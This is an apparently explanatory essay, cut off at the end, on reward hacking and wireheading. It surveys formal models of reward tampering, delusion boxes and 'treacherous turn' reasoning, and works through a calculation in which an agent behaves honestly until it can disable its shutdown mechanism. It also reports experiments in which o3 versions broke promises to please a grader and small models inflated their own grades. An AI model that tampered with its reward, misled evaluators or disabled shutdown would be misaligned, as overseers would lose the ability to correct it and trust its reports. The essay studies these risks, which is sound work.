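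Wang and Huang also want to predict the distortion before anyone uses the system. Engineers can often inspect a reward model, the program that scores the agent's work, and calculate how strongly it rewards each quality. If it rewards pleasing the user too strongly, the agent will probably flatter. Wang and Huang propose the index $\tilde w_i / w_i$ and state that the agent overinvests in a scored quality when the index is above 1 and underinvests when it is below 1. The example contradicts this when $r_1$ is 0.5. The index for the first quality is then 0.75, but the agent still overinvests in it, giving it 69 per cent of its effort, because the index for the other quality is even lower.

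Giving an agent more tools makes full evaluation harder. If every pair of tools can interact, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities to check and 100 tools create at least 5,050. With only three checks per tool, coverage would fall from 55 per cent to 6 per cent. Wang and Huang conclude that hacking gets worse without limit as tools multiply, but falling coverage alone doesn't imply this. In a version of the example with many equally valuable qualities and the same weight on each scored one, the loss peaks at 5.7 per cent of the best possible value, when the evaluation covers a third of the qualities. At 6 per cent coverage, the loss is only 2.4 per cent. The agent puts four times as much effort into each scored quality as into an unscored one, so a few scored qualities can't take much effort from the rest. The loss would keep growing only if those few carried more and more weight.

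### What the designer can do in reply

Wang and Huang call reward hacking an equilibrium, but they hold the evaluation fixed, so only the agent makes a choice. They have solved an optimisation problem that leaves out the designer's response. In the example, the designer could respond by changing the weight of the score.

| Weight on the scored quality ($r_1$) | Effort on the scored quality | Effort on the unscored quality | True value |
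|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.414 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.387 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.342 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.265 |

The designer's best reply is to score nothing, because the agent in the model always uses its whole unit of effort and the score only redirects it. Suppose instead that the agent works less without a score, though it still splits its effort evenly. If the designer can only choose between no score and a weight of 1, she should use the score whenever the agent would otherwise put in less than 0.9 units. She would know that the agent will neglect the second quality, but would accept this to get more effort. Neither of them would gain by changing course, so reward hacking would be part of an equilibrium. It would not be destructive in the sense used for the two farmers, since the agent prefers its own split to an even one.

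In one case that Holmstrom and Milgrom analyze, the principal's best reply is to offer no incentive at all. A homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not his attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. A bonus for speed would draw all his effort away from detail, so a fixed fee is best. The fixed fee works only if the builder will do some work without a bonus, as Holmstrom and Milgrom assume people will. A program that learns from reward alone has no such willingness, though a language model that has already learned from human writing might.

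They also suggest restricting what else the agent can do, especially when its main work is hard to measure. For an AI agent, that could mean fewer tools. Another response is to add more checks. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) shows that if each of $K$ independent checks catches a false claim with probability $s$, an agent can profitably fake at most a share $(1-s)^K$ of its claims. With three checks that each catch half of all false claims, that share is at most 12.5 per cent. The result requires that penalties at least cancel the gain from a false claim and that the checks don't share a blind spot. More checks also wouldn't stop an agent from neglecting something that nobody asked about, because that involves no false claim.

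### When the designer moves first

In a *Stackelberg game*, one player commits to a move and the other responds to it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes reward design as a game of this kind. The designer commits to a reward function, and the agent responds to it. An agent that hacks the reward function is like a contractor who takes advantage of a badly written contract.

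Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, work out the designer's best first move for a language model. (This is Haichuan Wang, not the Jiacheng Wang of the theorem.) Developers usually penalise a model for departing too far from its *base model*, the version they started with, because large departures can produce incoherent text. If the base model gives an answer $y$ with probability $p(y)$, the adjusted model gives it with a probability proportional to

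$$p(y)\,e^{r(y)/c}$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward and $c$ is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the base model gives a politically slanted answer 90 per cent of the time and a neutral one 10 per cent. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2, and $c$ is 1. If the designer uses these values as rewards, the neutral answer's share rises only to 23 per cent, and the user gets 1.23 on average. If the designer exaggerates, with rewards of 0 and 3, the share rises to 69 per cent and the user gets 1.69. Exaggerated rewards therefore serve the user better than accurate ones, because they offset the penalty, which keeps the model close to its original mix of answers.

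Wang and colleagues prove that when the reward has an upper limit, the best design gives the maximum reward to every answer above a certain value to the user and zero to every answer below it. Rayo and Becker's happiness function has the same shape for a different reason: their forager can't perceive small differences, whereas the language model can distinguish them but needs a strong incentive. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 judged their method's results better than or equal to those of rival methods in more than 66 per cent of comparisons on average.

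This model includes the reply that Wang and Huang left out, but it assumes that the designer has a good measure of what the user wants. Reward hacking appears in it only as a reason to limit the reward. If the measure is wrong, exaggeration magnifies the error. If a flattering answer that the measure wrongly prefers replaces the neutral one in the example, the same design raises the share of flattery from 23 to 69 per cent.

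### From gaming an evaluation to degrading it

Wang and Huang conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent will go beyond exploiting gaps in its evaluation and start to widen them. They call the earlier behaviour the *Goodhart regime* and the later one the *Campbell regime*, after two scholars who described such problems in social science. A teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, did something similar in 1989 when she gave her pupils answers to a statewide test, rather than just teaching to it, to improve her own rating.

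The argument depends on diminishing returns. Wang and Huang treat greater capability as a larger budget of effort. A weak agent gains most by doing the work, but each further unit of work adds less, and eventually confusing the evaluator may gain it more. In the example with two qualities, suppose each unit of effort spent making the output harder to assess earns the agent undeserved credit worth 0.1. Another unit of work is worth about 0.56 to an agent with a budget of 1, but only 0.1 once the budget reaches about 31. Beyond that point, the agent puts all its additional effort into confusing the evaluator. Its objective hasn't changed, which is why Wang and Huang compare the shift to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and stops when it becomes strong.

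They also suggest that greater capability could leave the designer worse off. In this example it doesn't, because the true value of the work stops rising but doesn't fall. It would fall only if the confusion also did damage, for instance by letting the agent neglect qualities the evaluation used to cover.

The conjecture needs an additional assumption, either undeserved credit or something like it. Under the theorem's formula, an agent that blinded the evaluator to the first quality would lose its reward for that quality, and its payoff would drop from 1.118 to 0.707. Degrading the evaluation benefits the agent only if a confused evaluator gives good marks. People may well give good marks to work that looks impressive and is hard to check. A designer could remove this benefit by giving low marks to anything the evaluator can't follow, but that would also penalise good work that is difficult.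 Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention weakening the incentive when an agent can manipulate the measure.

An agent in the Campbell regime produces work that the evaluator misjudges, like rocks disguised as diamonds, without editing the evaluator's code. If it does so deliberately, this is reward tampering in the broad sense. Wang and Huang also describe a passive version without tampering, in which more capable agents produce longer and more intricate work, so the same evaluation catches less. A designer who looked only at the scores might be unable to tell the two versions apart.

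## Whether an artificial agent would choose to control its own reward

An agent that could set its own reward wouldn't have to produce anything, whereas one that confuses its evaluator still has to produce something for the evaluator to misjudge. Whether an agent would choose to set its own reward depends on what it is trying to achieve, and researchers disagree about whether training an agent by reward makes it try to get reward.

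### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined an agent with a *delusion box*. Everything the agent observes, including its reward, passes through the box before it reaches the agent. With each action, the agent also sends the box a program that can alter the next observation. At the start the box alters nothing, and the agent can leave it that way or make it report anything.

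Ring and Orseau considered four idealised agents with unlimited computing power. Each chooses the action with the best expected future, given what it has learned, but the agents value different things.

| Agent | What it tries to maximise | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward it observes | Sets the reward to 1, the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, defined by its observations, as soon as possible | Fakes the observations that count as success |
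| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Does not use it consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent needs to be fairly sure that the box exists. Suppose it gives this a probability of $P$, and that in a world with a box it would earn an average reward of $r$ by ignoring it. Trying to use the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Ignoring it is worth at most $Pr + (1 - P)$, even if a world without a box would pay the full reward. Using the box is therefore better once

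$$P > \frac{1}{2 - r}.$$

If honest work yields a reward of $r = 0.5$, the agent uses the box by the time it is two-thirds sure. If $r = 0.9$, it may wait until it is 91 per cent sure.

The goal-seeking agent needs much less evidence, because each step of delay halves the value of its goal. If it could fake success in three steps and achieve it in ten, it would use the box once $P$ exceeded $2^{3-10}$, or about 0.8 per cent. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a lasting reason to leave the box alone, since it learns nothing from reports it has dictated itself.

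Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement-learning agent to a drug user, except that the agent can still reason and observe the world while it fakes its reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their view of the world with an invented one, which Ring and Orseau think is closer to what drugs do to people. They present most of their results as arguments rather than full proofs, and assume that the agents have already explored enough to know about the box.

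### Why tampering wins when nothing can stop it

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting prove a simpler result. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that one action, available in every state, always yields a reward of 1 by manipulating the measurement, and that honest actions yield at most $r < 1$ on average.

An agent that manipulates the measurement at every step collects

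$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

and no plan can do better, because 1 is the highest possible reward. Suppose the agent instead works honestly for one step and then does whatever is best. It gets at most $r$ now and at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ afterwards. The difference between the two plans is at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r.$$

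Since $1 - r$ is positive, tampering is always the better choice. The comparison doesn't depend on the discount factor, so making the agent more patient would not help. If honest work yields a reward of 0.5 per step and $\gamma$ is 0.99, a single honest step reduces the agent's return by 0.5. A lifetime of honest work has a discounted return of 50, compared with 100 for a lifetime of tampering.

A language model that grades its own answers and receives the grade as its reward fits these assumptions closely. It can write nonsense and give itself full marks. Africa and Ting also trained two small models this way, but the proof is about the best policy and doesn't establish whether a particular learner will find it.

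The most questionable assumption is that the agent can always tamper with its reward, which means that tampering today can never prevent it from getting reward tomorrow. Ring and Orseau's first set of agents are in the same position. Ring and Orseau note that these agents are immortal and have nothing to lose by using the box.

### The risk of being shut down

Suppose that each time the agent tampers, there is a probability $p$ that somebody notices and shuts it down for good, after which it receives nothing. It then reaches each further step of tampering with probability $1-p$, so constant tampering is worth

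$$\frac{1}{1 - \gamma(1-p)}.$$

Honest work carries no such risk and is still worth $r/(1-\gamma)$. Honest work is better if

$$p > \frac{(1-\gamma)(1-r)}{\gamma r}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $r = 0.5$, the threshold is about 1 per cent.

| Chance of shutdown per step | Constant tampering | Honest work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.5% | 66.9 | 50 |
| 1.01% | 50 | 50 |
| 5% | 16.8 | 50 |

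The threshold is the same if the agent tampers only once, because it would gain 0.5 immediately and risk a future worth 49.5. In this case patience matters a great deal, since a patient agent has more to lose. A less patient agent, with $\gamma = 0.9$, would be deterred only if the risk exceeded 11 per cent.

A small risk of shutdown is therefore enough to reverse the lemma's conclusion, but only if the agent can't remove the risk. Suppose the risk is 5 per cent now, but after 20 steps of honest work the agent will be able to disable the shutdown mechanism and tamper safely. Working honestly for 20 steps and then tampering for ever is worth $50 + 50 \times 0.99^{20}$, or about 91. The agent would behave perfectly for those 20 steps, so nobody could predict the tampering from its record.

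Ring and Orseau reached a similar conclusion when they let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to survive. The box supplies the maximum reward as long as the agent's code stays intact, so the agent only has to protect that code. They suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state, which it could reach by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. An agent that controls its reward may therefore be far from passive, unlike Niven's addict in his armchair.

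### Valuing the world instead of the signal

The reinforcement-learning agent uses the box because it values an observation. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed an agent that values the state of the world as far as it can infer it. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then uses the model to calculate how good things are. Hibbard took the idea from his concern for his dogs, who were out of sight as he wrote but who he believed were resting in the kitchen. Since he wanted them to be well, not just to seem well, he had reason to avoid anything that would leave him mistaken about them.

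Hibbard tested the idea on a tiny artificial world with three switches, each on or off. The switches follow a regular pattern, but at each step there is a 1 per cent chance that one of them breaks it. The agent sees two switches and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite what it sees, which is a simple delusion box. Hibbard proves that the agent does not overwrite its observations, because it would then lose track of the pattern after the first few breaks and its guesses would drift towards being right half the time.

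The protection against self-delusion comes from the agent's need for information, so it is weaker where information is worth less. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would place no extra value on continuing to observe, so it would have no reason either to delude itself or to avoid doing so. He demonstrates his approach with examples but does not prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

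The designer also has to describe what the agent should value before anyone knows what its model will look like. Hibbard gives the example of a rule that assigns the agent 1 when a man called John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. To apply the rule, the agent must identify John Smith and his health in the model it has learned. A bad model would cause trouble long before wireheading did. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard remarks that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

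Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, agree that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on the true state of the world. They add that an agent still learning which utility function it should have could shift the evidence towards one that is easier to satisfy. For example, a robot that learns its goals from its owner's reactions might prefer to learn that its owner likes an untidy house.

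### Judging plans by today's reward function

Hibbard's design deals with false inputs to the reward function, such as the disguised rocks, but it doesn't by itself stop an agent from rewriting the function. To prevent that, Everitt and colleagues recommend an idea they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber. The agent predicts where each plan would lead and scores the result with its current reward function. If that function rewards diamonds, a plan to rewrite it so that rocks count too scores badly, because the plan produces no extra diamonds.

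Hibbard rejects methamphetamine in the same way, by judging his life as an addict by what he cares about today.

The design creates a new game between the agent's present and future selves. If someone changes the reward function tomorrow, the agent will then pursue something different, so today's agent may want to prevent the change. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a version of their grid world in which the reward function wrongly favours rocks at the start. The agent corrects the error if it walks past the user, and it can also step on two tiles that change the settings directly.

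| How the agent judges plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the reward it will actually receive | Makes both rocks and diamonds count, then collects both |
| By its current function, allowing for how a change would alter its later behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By its current function, as if it would control all its later actions | Leaves the settings alone, does not avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds |
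| By what the user really wants, which it has to learn | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

The second agent resembles O'Donoghue and Rabin's sophisticate, since it foresees that its later selves will want something else and acts to stop them. The third resembles the naif. Naivety keeps the addict addicted, but it makes this agent safe to correct, because an agent that expects to keep its present aims sees no reason to resist an update. However, the agent also won't protect its reward function from accidental damage.

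The fourth agent might also go too far. It would influence the user's feedback only to make it more informative, but Everitt and colleagues point out that it could do so by interrogating the user by force.

These results depend on assumptions that could fail in practice, including that nobody else responds to the agent's reward function. If others could inspect it, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate. An agent that judges plans by its current reward function can also still feed that function false observations. In another grid world, the agent sees only four squares and can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues combine the design with Hibbard's and base the reward on what the agent believes about the diamonds. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly. Even then, the function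 could reward the wrong thing, as it did when the agent pushed a diamond in and out of the goal area.

### Does training by reward make reward the goal?

The delusion box and the lemma both concern agents that try to maximise reward. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that training by reward doesn't usually produce such an agent. Reward changes a program during training by making some actions more likely in particular situations. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the robot's tendency to recognise rubbish and put it away. If the robot later finds out about the button, it has no habit of pressing it, and doing so would only train it to press buttons.

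Turner answers the objection that training selects for programs that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for everything that reliably accompanies reward, such as rubbish being put in the bin. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving offspring, yet few people treat that as their overriding aim.

Textbook theorems guarantee that some algorithms will find the policy with the most reward. Turner objects that these theorems assume a learner that tries everything. If people learned that way, everyone would eventually seek out a sufficiently rewarding drug, even one on the other side of the world. A real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

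In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to *model-free policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a policy according to the rewards that followed its actions and don't plan with a model of the world. A small calculation shows how the argument works there. Let a learner choose repeatedly between honest work worth $r$ and a button worth 1, and let $q$ be its current probability of pressing. In the simplest method of this kind, each update raises the log-odds of pressing, $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, by an average of

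$$\eta\, q\,(1-q)\,(1-r),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The lemma's advantage of $1-r$ is still there, but multiplied by $q$. If the learner hardly ever presses, the advantage hardly affects it. The next table uses $\eta = 0.1$ and $r = 0.5$ and assumes that every update equals the average.

| Initial chance of pressing | Updates until it presses half the time |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 270 |
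| 1 in 100 | About 2,200 |
| 1 in a million | About 20 million |

In this model, always pressing the button is a stable equilibrium. Never pressing it is an unstable one, because any probability of pressing above zero grows. Whether a learner ends up tampering can therefore depend on how long it trains and how often it explores. Turner advises keeping the button away from the agent until it can foresee how pressing would change it. He expects that by then the agent will care about putting rubbish in the bin, and will see that it would stop doing so if it became devoted to the button.

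### Before the first dose

Addiction is a close comparison. A person who has never taken a drug has no craving for it, and in Redish's model the drug's learned value is zero until the first dose. *You misunderstand wireheading*, a short personal essay, applies the same reasoning to electrodes. Its author has never used one and so feels no urge to have one, but would expect to want little else after trying it.

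People who have never craved a drug still sometimes try it, because a friend offers it or because they have heard what it feels like. Niven's ordinary current addict chose the droud before he had felt any current. An agent that can plan could likewise tamper with its reward for the first time because it predicted the result, as Ring and Orseau's agents do. Inexperience therefore protects an agent that acts from habit much better than one that acts on predictions.

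People value both pleasure itself and particular things in the world. Turner thinks most of us don't wirehead because we have come to care about particular things, such as our dogs, and can see that wireheading would end that. He also concedes that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure.

### Learners that come to pursue reward

The strongest replies to Turner concern programs that learn how to learn. In the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern describes two neural networks that choose between a left and a right lever, where only the left one gives a reward. Both train by the same model-free method. The first network receives no information and learns to choose left. If the levers then swap, it keeps choosing left until further training slowly changes its behavior. The second network receives a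 record of its past rewards and trains while the levers occasionally swap. After a swap, it tries the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches without any adjustment to its connections, because training has given it a procedure for finding reward.

This shows that a simple training method can produce a program that tracks reward, so Turner's restriction to such methods doesn't fully protect his claim. But it doesn't show that the program would tamper with its reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. With two levers, getting the reward is the task, so the example can't reveal whether the program has that preference.

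In the same discussion, Seth Herd argues that a capable agent that plans by estimating future reward will optimise reward, and that people do this too, but badly. On his account, a man refuses Nozick's experience machine because the thought of his abandoned family is so vivid that it outweighs the pleasures he would have inside. Herd may be right, but his theory seems able to explain any refusal this way, and he doesn't know how to test it on people.

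Language models raise a further difficulty, which Turner said in 2022 he had not yet analysed. Before reinforcement learning begins, they have already absorbed a huge amount of human writing, including descriptions of reward, graders and programs that cheat. Training can therefore strengthen an idea of reward that the model already has, whereas a robot that learns from scratch starts without one. Turner has since accepted this point and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did before, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

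Good behaviour in training can't settle whether an agent would choose to control its own reward. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, observe that a program that pursues reward, one with a bundle of learned habits and one with an unrelated long-term goal could all behave in ways that training favours. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that reward-seeking is plausible because it is a simple goal that needs no roundabout reasoning, but that the same is true of a wider family of similar motives.

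To tell such motives apart, researchers have to change what a program believes about reward and see whether it behaves differently. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that the grader, the program that scores the model, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents claimed the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

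| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. Højmark and colleagues suggest that training on many kinds of task encourages this, because working out what the grader rewards is useful in all of them. Turner allowed for this possibility in 2022. Training a robot only to bin rubbish strengthens habits related to rubbish, but tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets have little in common except the reward.

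The experiment is good evidence that thoughts of reward play some part in what trained models do, but weaker evidence that a model would wirehead. A model that tries to satisfy its grader still does the task the grader scores, and nobody offered these models a reward for doing nothing. Højmark's team also counts a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or only as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself. A model of the second kind would stop seeking its grader's approval once the grader had no power over it.

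### Where the comparison with addicts fails

Portenoy's patient could say that her stimulator was ruining her life, but a program that aims only for reward gets everything it aims for by tampering with that reward. As far as anyone knows, it feels neither pleasure nor misery. The outcome is bad for its designer, who gets no work from it. It could be bad for the program by its own standards only if the program valued something else, such as putting rubbish in the bin, and it would then have a reason not to tamper.

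A program also need not have present bias. With an ordinary discount factor, it ranks the outcomes the same way at every point in time, so it avoids the conflict between present and future selves that traps O'Donoghue and Rabin's sophisticate. Present bias would make tampering harder to deter. In the shutdown example, an agent with a $\beta$ of 0.5 that expected to work honestly from the next step on would tamper now unless the risk exceeded 2 per cent, which is twice the threshold for an unbiased agent.

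A program also need not develop tolerance or suffer withdrawal. A reward of 1 is still 1 at the thousandth step, and if somebody restores the original scoring code, doing the task as intended yields the same reward as before. Past tampering doesn't make further tampering more worthwhile, so the program isn't addicted by Becker and Murphy's definition, however persistently it tampers.

A person's brain keeps learning whenever it is in use, so trying a drug always carries some risk of forming a habit. Developers, however, can stop training a program before they release it. If its connections then stay fixed, tampering with its reward once might not make it more likely to do so again. During training, a single chance act of tampering can start a habit that ends up in every copy the developers release.

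## What trained AI systems do when they can reach their own reward

An idealised agent can work out in advance what a delusion box will do for it, but a trained program has to learn this from experience. What it learns depends on the training method as well as the reward. In recent experiments, some programs that controlled their own reward tampered with it and gained by doing so, while others ended up with much less reward than they could have had.

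Experiments on language models also require a distinction between what a model does and why. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates reward hacking from *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on that reasoning. A model is seeking reward without hacking it if it could fake a test result but refrains because a grader would probably notice. Reward hacking also does not require reward-seeking, since a program can steer a boat in circles to collect points without having any concept of reward.

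### Models that mark their own work

The dominance lemma predicts that a model will give itself full marks if those marks are its reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting tested this on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds.

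In one version of the training, the reward came from an outside measure of the answer. In another, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's grade was the reward. The last two versions used the same prompts, so any difference between them must come from whether the grade set the reward.

Letting Llama's grade for its own work set its reward made a large difference for summaries, where "accuracy" means how closely the wording matches a reference summary. The reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. With outside marking, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Llama's average grade exceeded its average accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and by 0.55 when the grade had no effect on it. More than half of this grade inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and control of the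 reward added about 0.37.

Inflation was only about 0.20 for film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that a guaranteed high grade is more attractive when a task is ambiguous. But a model that does a task well also has less room to inflate its grade. If it classifies 80 per cent of reviews correctly and always gives itself full marks, its inflation is 0.20. Separating grades from reward removed most of the inflation on reviews and arithmetic, leaving it close to zero or negative.

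Llama mostly abandoned the tasks when it controlled its reward, but Mistral still got 75 per cent of the arithmetic right while inflating its own grades. Africa and Ting suggest that more capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward. But correct answers earned nothing extra in this version, so Mistral may have just kept an ability it already had.

This is reward tampering in the broad sense, although the researchers gave the models the controls, so the models didn't have to discover anything. It doesn't resemble addiction, because the models' reward went up, as the lemma predicts, and the only people worse off were those who wanted good summaries.

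A model can also learn to influence its own judgement. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, asked Qwen3.5-2B, an even smaller model, to score each of its answers from 0 to 9. Training used these scores to reinforce the answers, but didn't directly reinforce giving high scores. All 60 runs began with the same model and questions, but the trained models behaved differently. Some claimed to have human-like feelings, and one produced strings of hyphenated words.

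In at least one run, the model learned to praise its answer within the answer, calling it a draft worth a "full Band 10/10". This is reward hacking, because the praise earns a good mark without improving the work. The training method compares 16 answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so a model that gave all 16 answers a 9 would have nothing to learn from them. Zhong describes the work as a toy project. Its outcomes varied widely, which makes it hard to predict how a self-rewarding model will turn out.

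### A reward that can only pay so much

If tampering pays because it offers unlimited reward, a designer might prevent it by limiting the total. Chase Metoyer tests this idea in *Satisfied, Not Solving* with a *homeostatic* reward, which pays an agent for relieving its needs, much as eating relieves hunger. Metoyer's agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick up objects and to open doors. Each need is a number $h$ between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step. Together they make up the *drive*:

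$$D = h_1^2 + h_2^2 + h_3^2$$

The drive starts at $3 \times 0.25 = 0.75$, and the reward at each step is how much the drive falls. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1, while picking up an object or opening a door reduces the corresponding need to zero. Picking up a key when that need is 0.5 therefore gives a reward of about 0.25. If the needs grow and nothing relieves them, the reward is negative.

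Over an episode of $T$ steps, the rewards add up to

$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T.$$

Everything between the first and last terms cancels. The drive can't fall below zero, so the total can't exceed 0.75. Discounting doesn't raise this limit. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the total becomes

$$D_0 - (1-\gamma)\,(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-2} D_{T-1}) - \gamma^{T-1} D_T,$$

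and neither of the subtracted terms can be negative.

Metoyer used this reward in two grid puzzles. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. Solving either puzzle quickly earns almost 1 on top of the reward for relieving needs.

Some agents could also use a *reset* action that set all three needs to zero. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, this is tampering with the reward function's input, because the action changes the needs that the function reads, not the function itself. A reset at the start gives the full reward of 0.75. Later resets only recover the reward the agent has lost since the previous one. For example, if each need grows by 1/160 per step, it reaches 0.1 after 16 steps, and the drive is then 0.03. The agent has lost 0.03 in reward over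 those steps, and another reset restores it.

An agent that only resets its needs can therefore never earn more than 0.75, whereas one that resets once and then solves the puzzle earns most of that 0.75 plus nearly 1 more. Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts of each puzzle. On every DoorKey layout, the best solution found was worth at least 1.46 after discounting and used the reset once or twice. The dominance lemma doesn't apply here, because the best policy is to reset the needs and solve the puzzle rather than tamper constantly.

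### Satisfied agents that never learned the puzzle

The trained agents did much worse than that. Metoyer trained them for two million steps each with a standard method called PPO, which makes actions more likely if they turn out better than expected. Some runs also used *normalisation*, a common step that rescales the learning signals in each batch of experience. An agent counted as solving a puzzle if it succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time near the end of training.

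| Puzzle | Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved with reset available | Solved without reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In DoorKey as a whole, 2 of 80 agents solved the puzzle with the reset and 71 of 80 without it.

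The agents that failed behaved close to randomly rather than pressing the reset constantly. An agent choosing at random among its seven actions would reset on 14 per cent of steps. The DoorKey agents reset on only 6 to 10 per cent of steps when needs grew slowly, and on 19 to 27 per cent when needs grew faster. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent of them, and usually wandered until time had almost run out.

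Their needs stayed low throughout. They collected 93 to 96 per cent of the maximum reward available from relieving needs, but their total reward was only about 0.7, less than half that of the best solutions. Unlike the models that marked their own work, they failed by the measure they were trained to maximise. In that respect, they resemble an addict who is badly off by his own standards. But they showed no sign of compulsion, and in most cases there was no earlier, better behaviour for the reset to displace.

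The agents may have failed partly because a reset leaves little reward to guide them towards the door. Picking up the key gives a reward of about 0.25 at the start of an episode, but only about 0.01 16 steps after a reset when needs grow slowly. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents without any homeostatic reward did better than those that could reset it, solving DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs with normalisation on, and KeyCorridor in all 20.

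Metoyer suggests that the reset also makes it harder to learn from the reward for solving the puzzle. An agent acting at random uses the reset about 91 times in a full DoorKey episode, so it collects nearly all the available satisfaction by accident. It then learns mainly when to use the reset, because the small rewards from resetting are frequent and reaching the goal is rare. All but one of the 80 DoorKey agents reached the goal at least once, half of them within the first 27,000 or so steps, but hardly any learned to reach it reliably.

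Metoyer has not tested this explanation. Normalisation might make the problem worse by letting frequent rewards set the scale for everything else, but turning it off can't show whether it does, because agents trained only on the puzzle's own reward also never solved DoorKey without normalisation.

### Charging for the reset

Metoyer then subtracted a cost from the agent's reward each time it used the reset, in DoorKey with slow-growing needs and normalisation on.

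| Cost per reset | Solved | Share of steps spent on reset | Agents averaging at least one reset per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 20 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 19 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 7 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 0 of 20 |

A penalty of 0.1 can deter an agent from using the reset, even though the first reset would still yield 0.65, because solving the puzzle already relieves many of the agent's needs and the reset adds little to a good plan. Metoyer calculated that in a smaller version of DoorKey, the best plan stops using the reset once the penalty exceeds about 0.011.

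The penalty for pressing the reset also strongly affects an agent that has not yet learned anything. At 0.1 per press, 91 random presses subtract 9.1 from its reward per episode, far more than satisfaction can ever add. At 0.01, they subtract only 0.91. This may be why the higher penalty pushed agents away from the reset early enough to learn the puzzle, though they still learned more slowly than agents with no reset. Agents facing the lower penalty ended up pressing about 27 times per episode, although the best plan was to press once.

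A designer can penalize tampering only if she can detect it, so the remedy would not work on an agent that could hide a reset from her.

### Picking up the same key again and again

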